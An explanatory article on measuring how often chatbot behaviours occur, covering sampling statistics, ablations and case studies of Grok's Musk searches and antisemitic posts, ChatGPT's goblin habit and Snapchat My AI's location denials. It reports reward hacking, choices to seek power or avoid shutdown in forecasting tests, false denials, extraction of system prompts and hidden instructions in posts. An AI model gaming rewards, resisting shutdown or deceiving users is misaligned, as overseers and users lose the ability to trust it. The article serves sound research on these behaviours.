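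Temperature zero is unsuitable for measuring how often a behaviour occurs. In the earlier example of a chatbot that opens with "Yes" 1% of the time, the software would choose "No" on every attempt, because probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 are far from a tie. A thousand attempts would give a rate of zero for a reply that about one user in a hundred receives. Yuan and colleagues recommend using ordinary random sampling over many runs and reporting the average with error bars.

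### When the prompt isn't quite the same

Two attempts with the same visible message may also have different contexts. Many open models come with a template that writes today's date into the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only that date for six such models. Between any two dates from 2024 to 2026, the answers to a median of 6.6% of test questions switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about the same as changing the batch size.

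The overall scores hardly moved because most of the switches cancelled out, but that doesn't help someone who cares about one particular reply. The wording of the final answer differed in 38% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the model. On one small model, changing the date also caused 15% to 32% of the jailbreaks that the researchers had reproduced to fail. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a screenshot a week later could therefore fail just because the date has changed.

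Providers can also change the model between attempts. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5's answers shifted on exactly the September days when it gave a different date for the end of its training data.

### The chance of seeing a behaviour at least once

If a behaviour has a rate of p, the chance that one attempt doesn't show it is 1 − p. The chance that n attempts all fail to show it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

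1 − (1 − p)^n

This assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another, and that p stays the same. Asking again in the same conversation breaks independence, since the earlier reply is part of the context. A memory feature can break it too, even in a new conversation. A hundred fresh attempts in one hour are closer to independent, but they share a date and a model version, so they measure the rate under that hour's conditions.

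| Behaviour rate | Chance of a sighting in 20 attempts | Chance in 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.01% | About 3 million |

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts, n is 298.07, so 299 attempts are needed. A hundred attempts, which people often expect to be enough, would miss it more than a third of the time.

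The same equation gives an upper limit after a test that finds nothing. With no hits in 20 attempts, setting (1 − p)^20 equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. If the true rate were higher than that, 20 misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The test is therefore evidence against a claim that the chatbot does this in a quarter of conversations, but the rate could still be one in ten. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, such as 1% after 300 misses.

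OpenAI used this arithmetic when it had five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 public conversations and searched the results for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. It noted that a behaviour with a rate of 0.003%, or 3 divided by 100,000, would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. That rate is an average over many different conversations, most of which would never lead to the behaviour. Someone who repeats one prompt from a screenshot measures the rate for that prompt, which could be thousands of times higher or lower.

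### Why people share the rare replies

A one-in-a-million behaviour should appear about 100 times in 100 million conversations. By chance the count might be 80 or 120, but the probability that it is zero is about 4 in 10^44. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that widely used language models process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, the same behaviour would appear about a thousand times.

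Hardly anyone posts a screenshot of an ordinary answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a strange reply in one of every million conversations, and one in ten of the users who receive it posts it. After 100 million conversations, there would be about ten alarming screenshots. Readers may well think the chatbot often replies this way, but a researcher who ran the same prompt 1,000 times would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing the reply again.

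A viral output can also come from a prompt that produces it often. If 200 people type an unusual prompt that gives an alarming reply half the time, they will also get about 100 alarming replies, and their screenshots could look exactly like the others. Twenty attempts with the full context would easily distinguish the two cases, which is one of the best reasons to rerun a prompt even when nobody doubts the screenshot.

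The original reply shouldn't be included in the count. If a researcher gets no hits in 50 attempts and then adds the original reply, the result becomes one in 51, or about 2%. The researcher only ran the test because the original reply was a hit, so including it guarantees at least one hit.

The same selection affects replications on social media. If 30 people each try a prompt ten times and the true rate is 1%, about three of them will see the behaviour. Those three are the most likely to post, and their posts will suggest a rate of at least one in ten. Some of the other 27 may say that the screenshot is fake. The 300 attempts together would give a good estimate, but only if everyone reported their results, including failures to reproduce the behaviour.

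### How sure is the measured rate?

A confidence interval gives a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. Three hits in 50 attempts is a measured rate of 6%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 16.5%. The "95%" means that if many researchers ran tests like this and calculated their intervals the same way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 60 hits in 1,000 attempts, the measured rate is still 6%, but the interval narrows to between 4.6% and 7.7%.

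Different ways of calculating these intervals give slightly different results. For no hits in 20, most statistical software gives an upper limit of 17% instead of 14%, because it allows 2.5% for error at each end of the range. The 14% figure puts the whole 5% at the top, which makes sense when the rate can't go below zero.

Small samples cause even more trouble in comparisons. Say a researcher runs a prompt 50 times with a user's custom instructions and gets three threats, then runs it 50 times without them and gets none. It looks as if the instructions caused the threats. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven if the instructions made no difference. There are 100 replies, half from each condition, and three of them are threats. The chance that all three fall in the first half is:

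(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) ≈ 0.121

All three hits could just as easily have fallen in the other half, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.24. Even if the instructions had no effect, nearly a quarter of such experiments would split three to none. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim a difference. With 50 attempts in each group, six hits against none would meet that threshold (p = 0.027), but five against none would narrowly miss it (p = 0.056).

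A p-value of 0.24 doesn't show that the instructions are harmless either. The intervals for the two conditions overlap (1.3% to 16.5% with the instructions, zero to 7.1% without), so the data are consistent with both a large effect and no effect. The sensible next step is to run more attempts. If the proportions stayed the same with 100 attempts in each group, six hits against none, the p-value would be about 0.03.

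The number of attempts needed depends on the claim. Twenty are enough for "it always says this". Showing that a reply appears in fewer than 1% of conversations takes about 300 attempts in which it never appears. Measuring a rate of around 10% to within three percentage points takes nearly 400.

### Deciding what counts before looking

These calculations only work if the researcher fixes the number of attempts and the definition of the behaviour in advance. Stopping as soon as the behaviour appears, though tempting, tends to make a rare behaviour look more common than it is. A researcher who sees the first threat on attempt 12 would report "one in 12", even if the true rate is much lower. If the true rate is 1% and many people stop at their first hit, the rates they report will average about 4.7%.

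Counting near misses can change the result too. If a researcher with three threats in 50 attempts also counts three replies that are merely cold, the p-value falls from 0.24 to 0.027. Someone who didn't know which replies came from which condition could apply the definition of a threat more fairly.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI did this on a large scale. The team predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways. It fixed its predictions, and the instructions for the language model that would score the replies, before anyone looked at the results from real use. The predictions were therefore blind, but they didn't strictly come before the release, because the team had updated its method after GPT-5.4 came out.

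A fixed scoring rule can still misclassify replies. In part of their work, Jones and colleagues counted a reply as useful instructions for making a dangerous substance if it contained a particular keyword, so a safety warning that used the keyword would also count. Such errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. If an automatic scorer wrongly flags one ordinary reply in 200, then 1,000 replies will include about five false alarms. If the true rate is one in 1,000, only about one flagged reply in six will show the behaviour, so somebody has to read the flagged replies.

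### Did GPT-4 take a winter break?

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving shorter code or explaining a task instead of doing it. One popular theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December, and did the same when its system prompt gave a December date.

Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested the theory through OpenAI's API. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December, and collected 477 replies for each. The May replies averaged 4,298 characters and the December replies 4,086. He reported a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ from a t-test, which accounts for how much individual replies vary. By that calculation, chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference.

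*Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, thought Lynch's test was invalid because the lengths don't follow a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve). Arawjo used a different kind of test and found no significant difference. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a second-hand summary, describes an attempted replication by an unnamed person, with 80 replies for each month and a p-value of about 0.089. This may have been Arawjo's attempt, but the summary says the test was a t-test, which doesn't quite match van der Watt's account.

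| | Lynch | The replication with 80 replies a month |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per month | 477 | 80 |
| Test | t-test | t-test, according to the summary |
| p-value | Below 0.00000023 | About 0.089 |

The smaller sample could explain the disagreement even if neither person made a mistake. Lynch's p-value implies that the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If the true difference was exactly the 212 characters he found, an experiment with 80 replies a month would reach significance only about 56% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take nearly 190 replies a month. A p-value of 0.089 from 80 replies a month is therefore compatible with both Lynch's result and no difference at all.

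Arawjo's objection to the t-test is weaker than it sounds. The test compares averages, and the average of 477 lengths roughly follows a bell curve even if the individual lengths don't, unless a few replies are enormously long. Tests that don't assume a bell curve often compare rankings instead of averages, so they test something different and can give a different result. Van der Watt doesn't say which alternative Arawjo used.

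The bigger problem is that Lynch's result, even if correct, would not show a winter break. He used one task and compared two months. The difference was about 5%, which is hardly what users meant by laziness, and a shorter program can be better. To show a winter break, he would have needed to test several tasks on dates throughout the year and find a dip around December. Ximalaya Technology Team also date the complaints from an OpenAI event on 6 November, so the complaints seem to have started before December.

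Later work makes the seasonal explanation seem even less necessary. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date altered the length of individual answers by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model, though they didn't test for a December effect. Some of those changes may cancel out over many answers, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Lynch's. For one Llama model, January dates changed the output five times as much as a typical date did. For Mistral and gpt-oss, the year mattered most. So Lynch may have been right that the date in the system prompt affected GPT-4's replies, even if the winter explanation is wrong.

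### Estimating rates that are too low to sample

Few researchers can afford three million attempts to find a one-in-a-million behaviour. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a way to forecast such behaviours from much smaller tests. They started from the fact that some prompts are far more likely than others to produce a given reply. They call the chance for a particular prompt its elicitation probability. If n users send prompts with probabilities p_1 to p_n, one reply each, the chance that at least one user gets the behaviour is:

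1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

The sighting formula applies here too, with a different rate for every prompt. If a thousand prompts each have a 0.1% chance of producing a bad reply, sending each one once gives a 63% chance of at least one bad reply. A developer who tested any one of them 20 times would probably conclude that the prompt was safe.

The researchers could measure the probability of a very rare reply without sampling until it appeared. They chose a specific reply and multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, as in the earlier calculation for exact reproduction. This takes a single pass through the model, even for a reply that would appear once in a billion attempts. The method requires token probabilities, so outsiders can seldom use it on the newest models.

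The forecast is based on the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. The method converts each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are, and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts. In an invented example, the worst prompt in every hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in every thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst in 100,000 should have 10%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts without seeing a bad reply would therefore have good reason to expect one after release.

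Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the right answer 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. Some errors were much larger, and the average across all the settings was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

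In a test closer to a typical viral output, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of five percentage points. The researchers admit that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open conversation.

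All these tests covered at most a thousandfold increase, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would mean running a billion prompts. They also relied on later prompts being of the same kind as earlier ones, but real users change what they type, especially after seeing a screenshot they want to copy. Fitting a curve to a handful of extreme values is also risky. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks for a related method, including whether the result changes when the researcher moves the cut-off for an extreme value.

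Another approach, importance sampling, makes a rare reply more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, then collecting replies from that version. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version than from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a hit. With 500 replies, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct attempts would find no harmful replies 95% of the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) objects that this method deliberately causes many failures, which could be dangerous if the model is acting in the real world. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

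In June 2026, Williams and colleagues used a more direct method. They removed the last reply from real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write a replacement, and counted the bad replies. Across three GPT-5 releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In 13 comparisons, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in seven.

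For GPT-5.4, the new method did only about as well overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, and it was more accurate on just 11 of the 20 behaviours. Its worst prediction was for a form of reward hacking (getting credit in a way the developers didn't intend). The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from changes in what users asked. The team calculated that if the two systems had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI could work with its own models, software and users' actual conversations. An outsider who tries to measure the rate of a viral reply through the API usually has to guess at all three.

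## Which part of the context produced the behaviour?

Once a researcher can produce a behaviour at a measurable rate, they can change the context and see whether the rate changes. Removing one part and running the rest again is an ablation. It works best in a fixed order:

1. Run the fullest context available many times and measure the behaviour rate. If the behaviour never appears, there is nothing to take apart yet.
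2. Remove one part, leave everything else alone, and measure the rate again.
3. Put the part back and check that the rate recovers. Then do the same with the next part.
4. Keep only the parts that made a difference, and reword them to see whether the meaning matters or the exact words do.

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and the chatbot begs not to be deleted. The user's custom instructions tell it to write like a captive who dreams of escape, and the product has also added some memories of old chats. A test might give these invented results:

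| Context | Pleas in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Everything included | 41 |
| Memory removed | 38 |
| Memory restored, custom instructions removed | 0 |
| Custom instructions restored | 43 |
| Custom instructions reworded | 36 |

The memories make no clear difference, but the pleas disappear without the custom instructions. They return when the researcher restores the instructions, so a change to the model halfway through is unlikely to explain their disappearance. Alternating between the conditions guards against this even better than finishing one before starting the next. The reworded instructions work about as well as the originals, so the idea of a captive matters more than the exact wording.

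Removing a line also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. Even a different date in the system prompt can change some answers, so a useful control is to remove an unrelated line of about the same length. Some parts can't be removed without making later messages unclear. If a user wrote "Why?" after an earlier reply, for example, it is better to replace that reply with a neutral one than to delete it.

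### When two instructions matter only together

Imagine a chatbot with two instructions, one to match the tone of the message it is answering and one not to worry about offending people. A user sends it a rude message. The table gives invented rates of abusive replies for all four combinations:

| | Without "don't worry about offending" | With "don't worry about offending" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "match the tone" | 0.1% | 0.5% |
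| With "match the tone" | 0.5% | 12% |

Either instruction alone raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The two together would raise it to 0.9% if their effects added, or to 2.5% if they multiplied. The actual rate with both is 12%. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it happens because one instruction prompts rudeness and the other removes a restraint on it.

When two instructions interact, the behaviour can't be divided between them. Removing either instruction from the full prompt lowers the rate by 11.5 percentage points, so together they seem to account for 23 points of a rate that is only 12%. But adding either one alone to an empty prompt has little effect.

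The opposite problem arises when either instruction alone can produce the behaviour. If the rate is 12% with one or both instructions and 0.1% with neither, removing one at a time doesn't change the rate, so neither appears to contribute. A researcher should test adding each part to a bare context as well as removing each from the full one. With ten parts, this means 22 conditions, including the full and bare contexts, or 6,600 replies at 300 attempts each. Testing every combination would take 1,024 conditions and more than 300,000 replies.

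### Why did Grok 4 look up Elon Musk's opinions?

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, tried it by typing "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." On his first attempt, the app showed Grok searching the web for Musk's stance and searching X for Musk's posts on the subject. It found 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel". Willison published a video and a share link in which readers could open the searches.

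When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". Willison had seen two other examples of the Musk search. The search didn't happen every time, but four runs that people chose to post can't establish how often it did.

The simplest explanation was a hidden instruction to consult Musk. Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and then for its search tool's instructions, and neither text he got back mentioned Musk. The prompt Grok returned told it to look for sources representing all parties when a controversial question needed a search, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. If both texts were accurate, the behaviour didn't come from an explicit instruction in either one.

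Willison then changed "who do you" to "who should one", following a tip from the user who had got the answer "Palestine". Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, and wrote a long answer with a comparison table despite the request for one word. He didn't report any search for Musk's views this time.

Willison guessed that the model "knows" it is Grok 4, that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so when somebody asks for its opinion, its reasoning often leads to Musk's. He also thought xAI probably hadn't intended this. Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer quoted in SFist's *The Grok Chatbot Is Apparently Programmed to Check for Elon Musk's Opinions* (2025), thought the behaviour was "baked into the core of Grok" but didn't know how. Neither explanation had been tested much, and Willison had reported only one run of each wording.

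Questions that other people asked Grok help a little in identifying the cause. When the news agency AFP asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok checked the polls and then Musk's posts. It found that his latest posts didn't mention the election, but still compared one candidate's proposals with "Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, Grok didn't cite Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok referred to Musk when asked about American immigration policy, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

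The mango question is a poor control for Willison's original prompt because it differs in two ways. It is uncontroversial, and it doesn't ask what Grok itself thinks.

| | Asks for Grok's own view | Asks in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial subject | "Who do you support…": Musk search on the first attempt | "Who should one support…": no Musk search reported |
| Uncontroversial subject | | "What's the best type of mango?": no reference to Musk |

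None of these tests asked for Grok's own view on an uncontroversial subject. Asking "Which type of mango do you like best?" would show whether a request for Grok's own view is enough to produce the behaviour, or whether the subject also has to be controversial.

Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation of 15 July, which was close to his own guess. xAI said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it was an AI with no opinion and that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI also fixed a related problem. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and sometimes found the meme in which it had called itself MechaHitler.

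xAI's statement makes the guess more credible, but the company gave no counts, and the new line doesn't test the explanation. An instruction to ignore Musk's beliefs should reduce the searches whatever caused them, just as aspirin can cure a headache that had nothing to do with a lack of aspirin. A better test would be to edit the line "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" so that it names a different company. If Willison was right, searches for Musk should become rarer, unless the model had also learned in training who made it.

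### Which instructions led to Grok's antisemitic posts?

The older version of Grok, which answered people publicly on X, produced the "Mecha-Hitler" posts a day before Grok 4's release. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how they began. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok claimed that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up" in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which 20th-century figure was best suited to deal with "this problem", Grok chose Adolf Hitler.

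xAI explained the posts a few days later. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. It affected the code that prepares Grok's input, and was live for 16 hours. xAI's ablations singled out three lines, about offending politically correct people, reflecting a post's tone and giving engaging, human-like replies.

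According to the company, these lines made Grok go along with hateful posts earlier in the thread, and sometimes set aside its "core values" to give an engaging answer. Each reply would become part of the thread for the next one, so the hostility could build up.

This is a plausible account of the Steinberg thread, which contained an inflammatory post and a leading question. It is less convincing for the hateful posts that, according to Engadget, appeared without any prompting. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* also mentions posts without a clear prompt, although Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". However, the blogger thezvi warned in *No, Grok, No* that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a post that looks unprompted may have been prompted.

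Outsiders couldn't check the ablations because xAI didn't publish the test threads, the number of attempts or the behaviour rates. It also didn't say whether each line caused hateful replies alone or only together with the others, which would have required testing all eight combinations of the three lines. The old instructions contained other lines too. Blaze Media's *Grok issues a formal apology* mentions an instruction to be "maximally based", internet slang for being proudly indifferent to what people think. That sounds at least as risky as telling a chatbot to be engaging. Perhaps xAI removed it and found no effect, but outsiders can't tell without the results.

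### What the published prompts could and couldn't show

xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May 2025, when it blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Outsiders could therefore compare versions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on the morning of 8 July that an earlier version had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The new one told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them.

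| Date in July 2025 | Change | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | xAI adds the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims | Yes |
| 7, about 11 pm Pacific | The old instructions come back by accident | No |
| 8 | xAI removes the line about politically incorrect claims and stops Grok's text replies | Yes |
| 15 | xAI brings back permission for politically incorrect claims | Yes |

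The first date is uncertain. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates that change to the weekend, but a programmer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it happened on Monday, 7 July.

Many people blamed lines in Grok's published prompt. Willison's 10 July entry in *14 posts tagged “grok”* called them his "best guess" at the root of the problem. Two days later xAI blamed different lines, and Willison found that the one about offending politically correct people wasn't anywhere in the published history. Someone who had rebuilt the prompt from the public record and removed one line at a time would have been testing the wrong text. xAI's staff were updating the public copy by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate this.

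The timing favours xAI's explanation, because the Hitler posts came after the old instructions returned and at least a day after the weekend change. But the newly published lines were still in the prompt that morning, so the two sets of instructions may have worked together. xAI then withdrew both within hours of each other, so the end of the episode doesn't show which set was responsible either. The company evidently didn't consider the published line dangerous by itself. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a revised prompt that still allowed politically incorrect claims but now required "empirical evidence".

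There were other possible causes. A user quoted by thezvi pointed out that a much larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings about posts on X and web search results. Without those warnings, Grok might have treated a stranger's post as a reliable source.

*The New York Times* used the published prompts to put 41 political questions to Grok through its API under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but blamed the left under the July one, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers to the same questions. Because the reporters changed the prompt themselves, this is better evidence of the prompt's influence than a comparison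 of old screenshots.

The results were also less one-sided than the headline suggests. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the *Times* as reporting that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left. The Decoder restated the leftward shift as Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which is a different claim. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, tossing a coin for each answer would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. The pattern by subject is more informative, since the rightward changes were mostly about government and the economy and the leftward ones mostly about social issues. The reporters also swapped whole prompts, so their test couldn't identify which line was responsible.

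### Could a few lines really be enough?

Some people doubted that any instruction could explain the antisemitic posts. Ian Bicking, whose comment Willison added to his post, argued that other companies' models can't be pushed into racism and Nazism "with a system prompt tweak". In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University thought a change in training was a more likely cause. He was discussing the published line, before xAI had identified the others, but his argument would apply to them too. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler.

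xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model. There is some evidence on its side, because thezvi noted that, by all reports, only the public Grok had misbehaved and the private version in the Grok tab hadn't. If both used the same model, the difference must have come from the context. But the public bot's worst replies were visible to millions of people, and those in private chats weren't.

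xAI and its critics may both be right. Suppose xAI's ablations were sound, and the hateful replies stopped when staff removed the three lines. That would show that the lines mattered for this model, but it couldn't show that the model's training was harmless, because the training was the same in every run. To test Bicking's claim, a researcher could put the same instructions and the same thread into Grok and another company's model. If only Grok praised Hitler, and only with the three lines present, then both the lines and something about the model would be necessary.

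### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

In a milder case, OpenAI investigated the training as well as the prompt. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even bigger with GPT-5.4.

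OpenAI found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt included instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", but the part that OpenAI published doesn't mention any creatures.

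These percentages don't prove that the personality caused the goblin mentions, since people who choose the Nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI next addressed this by comparing answers to the same task that included "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, an automatic system gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward designed to teach the Nerdy style favoured answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how strong the preference was.

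Goblins also turned up in answers given without the Nerdy prompt, which a reward for Nerdy answers doesn't immediately explain. OpenAI therefore tracked how often goblins were mentioned during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions stayed much rarer without it, but they rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 5%, the rate without it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.1%, which is also a fivefold increase.

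This can happen because the same weights produce the answers in both cases, so training that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. OpenAI also described a feedback loop. The company reuses some of a model's answers as examples for the model to imitate in later training. Once "goblin" was common in those answers, it could get into the examples, and the next round of training would make it even more common. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5.

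In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option but had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. Removing the prompt had therefore removed the strongest trigger but not the habit itself. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention the creatures, and it published a command that launches Codex without that instruction. Anyone can use the command to run an ablation. If the mentions return, the instruction was suppressing a habit that the model already had.

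OpenAI's explanation is much better supported than xAI's, since it has figures at each stage and accounts for goblins both with and without the Nerdy personality. It is still the company's own account, and OpenAI wrote only that "the evidence suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in that reward, but the post doesn't describe such a test. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if a later model mentions fewer goblins, it will be hard to tell which change contributed more.

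### Triggers in the context and causes in training

A trigger is something in the context that makes the behaviour more likely in a particular model. A training cause is something in the model's training that gave it the tendency to respond that way. The Nerdy prompt was a trigger for goblins, and the reward was probably a training cause. Finding one doesn't rule out the other, and each needs its own kind of comparison:

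| Claim | What to compare | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| This line is a trigger | The same model with and without the line | Anyone with the context and access to the model |
| Two lines are a trigger only together | The same model with both, either and neither | Anyone with the context and access to the model |
| The model's training matters | Different models given the same context | Outsiders, though the models differ in many ways |
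| This reward or data caused the tendency | Two models trained alike except for the reward or data | Usually only the company that trains the model |

Outsiders often can't establish that training caused a behaviour, but they can look for content in the output that wasn't in the context. In May 2025, Grok answered a question about a baseball player's pay with a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change that instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An instruction like that supplies the subject, so there is little need to look to training to explain why it came up.

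The known part of the Nerdy prompt includes an instruction to be playful but doesn't mention goblins. If neither the missing part nor the user mentioned them, the model's preference for goblins must have come from training. Some of the content of Grok's antisemitic posts, such as the surname Steinberg, may have come from the thread. Grok could have learned the rest in training or found it by searching X, so a researcher would need to see the search results before attributing it to the training data.

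If a developer fixes only the trigger, the behaviour will probably return under other prompts. To fix the surname problem, xAI instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. The company later had to add the words "even when asked" to the instruction.

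## What does a successful or failed replication show?

In April 2023, people noticed that My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, denied knowing where they were. In one set of screenshots, viewed more than a million times, it told a user that it didn't know their location and then told them where to find the nearest McDonald's. Kahn and Robison (2023) report in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* that *Fortune* got similar exchanges when it tried the chatbot.

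This success shows that My AI could contradict itself in this way, at that time, for a user whose phone shared its location with Snapchat. It also makes the screenshots more believable, although any one of them could still be fake. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, so the contradiction could have appeared every time or one time in 30.

The cause is less certain. A software developer, David An, had got My AI to repeat its hidden instructions, which included the user's city and local time. One instruction was not to mention the location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue". Kahn and Robison inferred that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, seemed to have told My AI to deny having the information. But a chatbot can follow the instruction they quote without making a false statement.

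My AI may simply have had a habit of denying that it held personal data. Vice's *Snapchat Jumps on AI Hype Train With Bot That Says the N-Word* reports two similar denials, in which the chatbot told a reporter that it had no access to users' ages and didn't store conversations. A Snapchat spokesperson said that the chatbot took users' ages into account and that the company stored conversations. An instruction about location wouldn't explain either denial. Snap could have tested for such a habit by asking the location question with and without the line that An found.

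Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, objected to calling any of this lying, because lying requires intent and, in her view, chatbots have none. Repeating the test can't settle whether they have intent, because a program that meant to deceive and one that merely continued the text in a likely way could produce the same denial. The user would get false information in either case.

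### Claims that need more than a successful rerun

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a threat from a chatbot in 40 of 100 attempts. Threats may still be very rare in general. If only one conversation in 100,000 contains anything like the prompt, such prompts will lead to threats in about four conversations per million. To claim that the chatbot often threatens people, the researcher would need a rate from a sample of ordinary conversations. To claim that it does so unprompted, they would also need the complete context.

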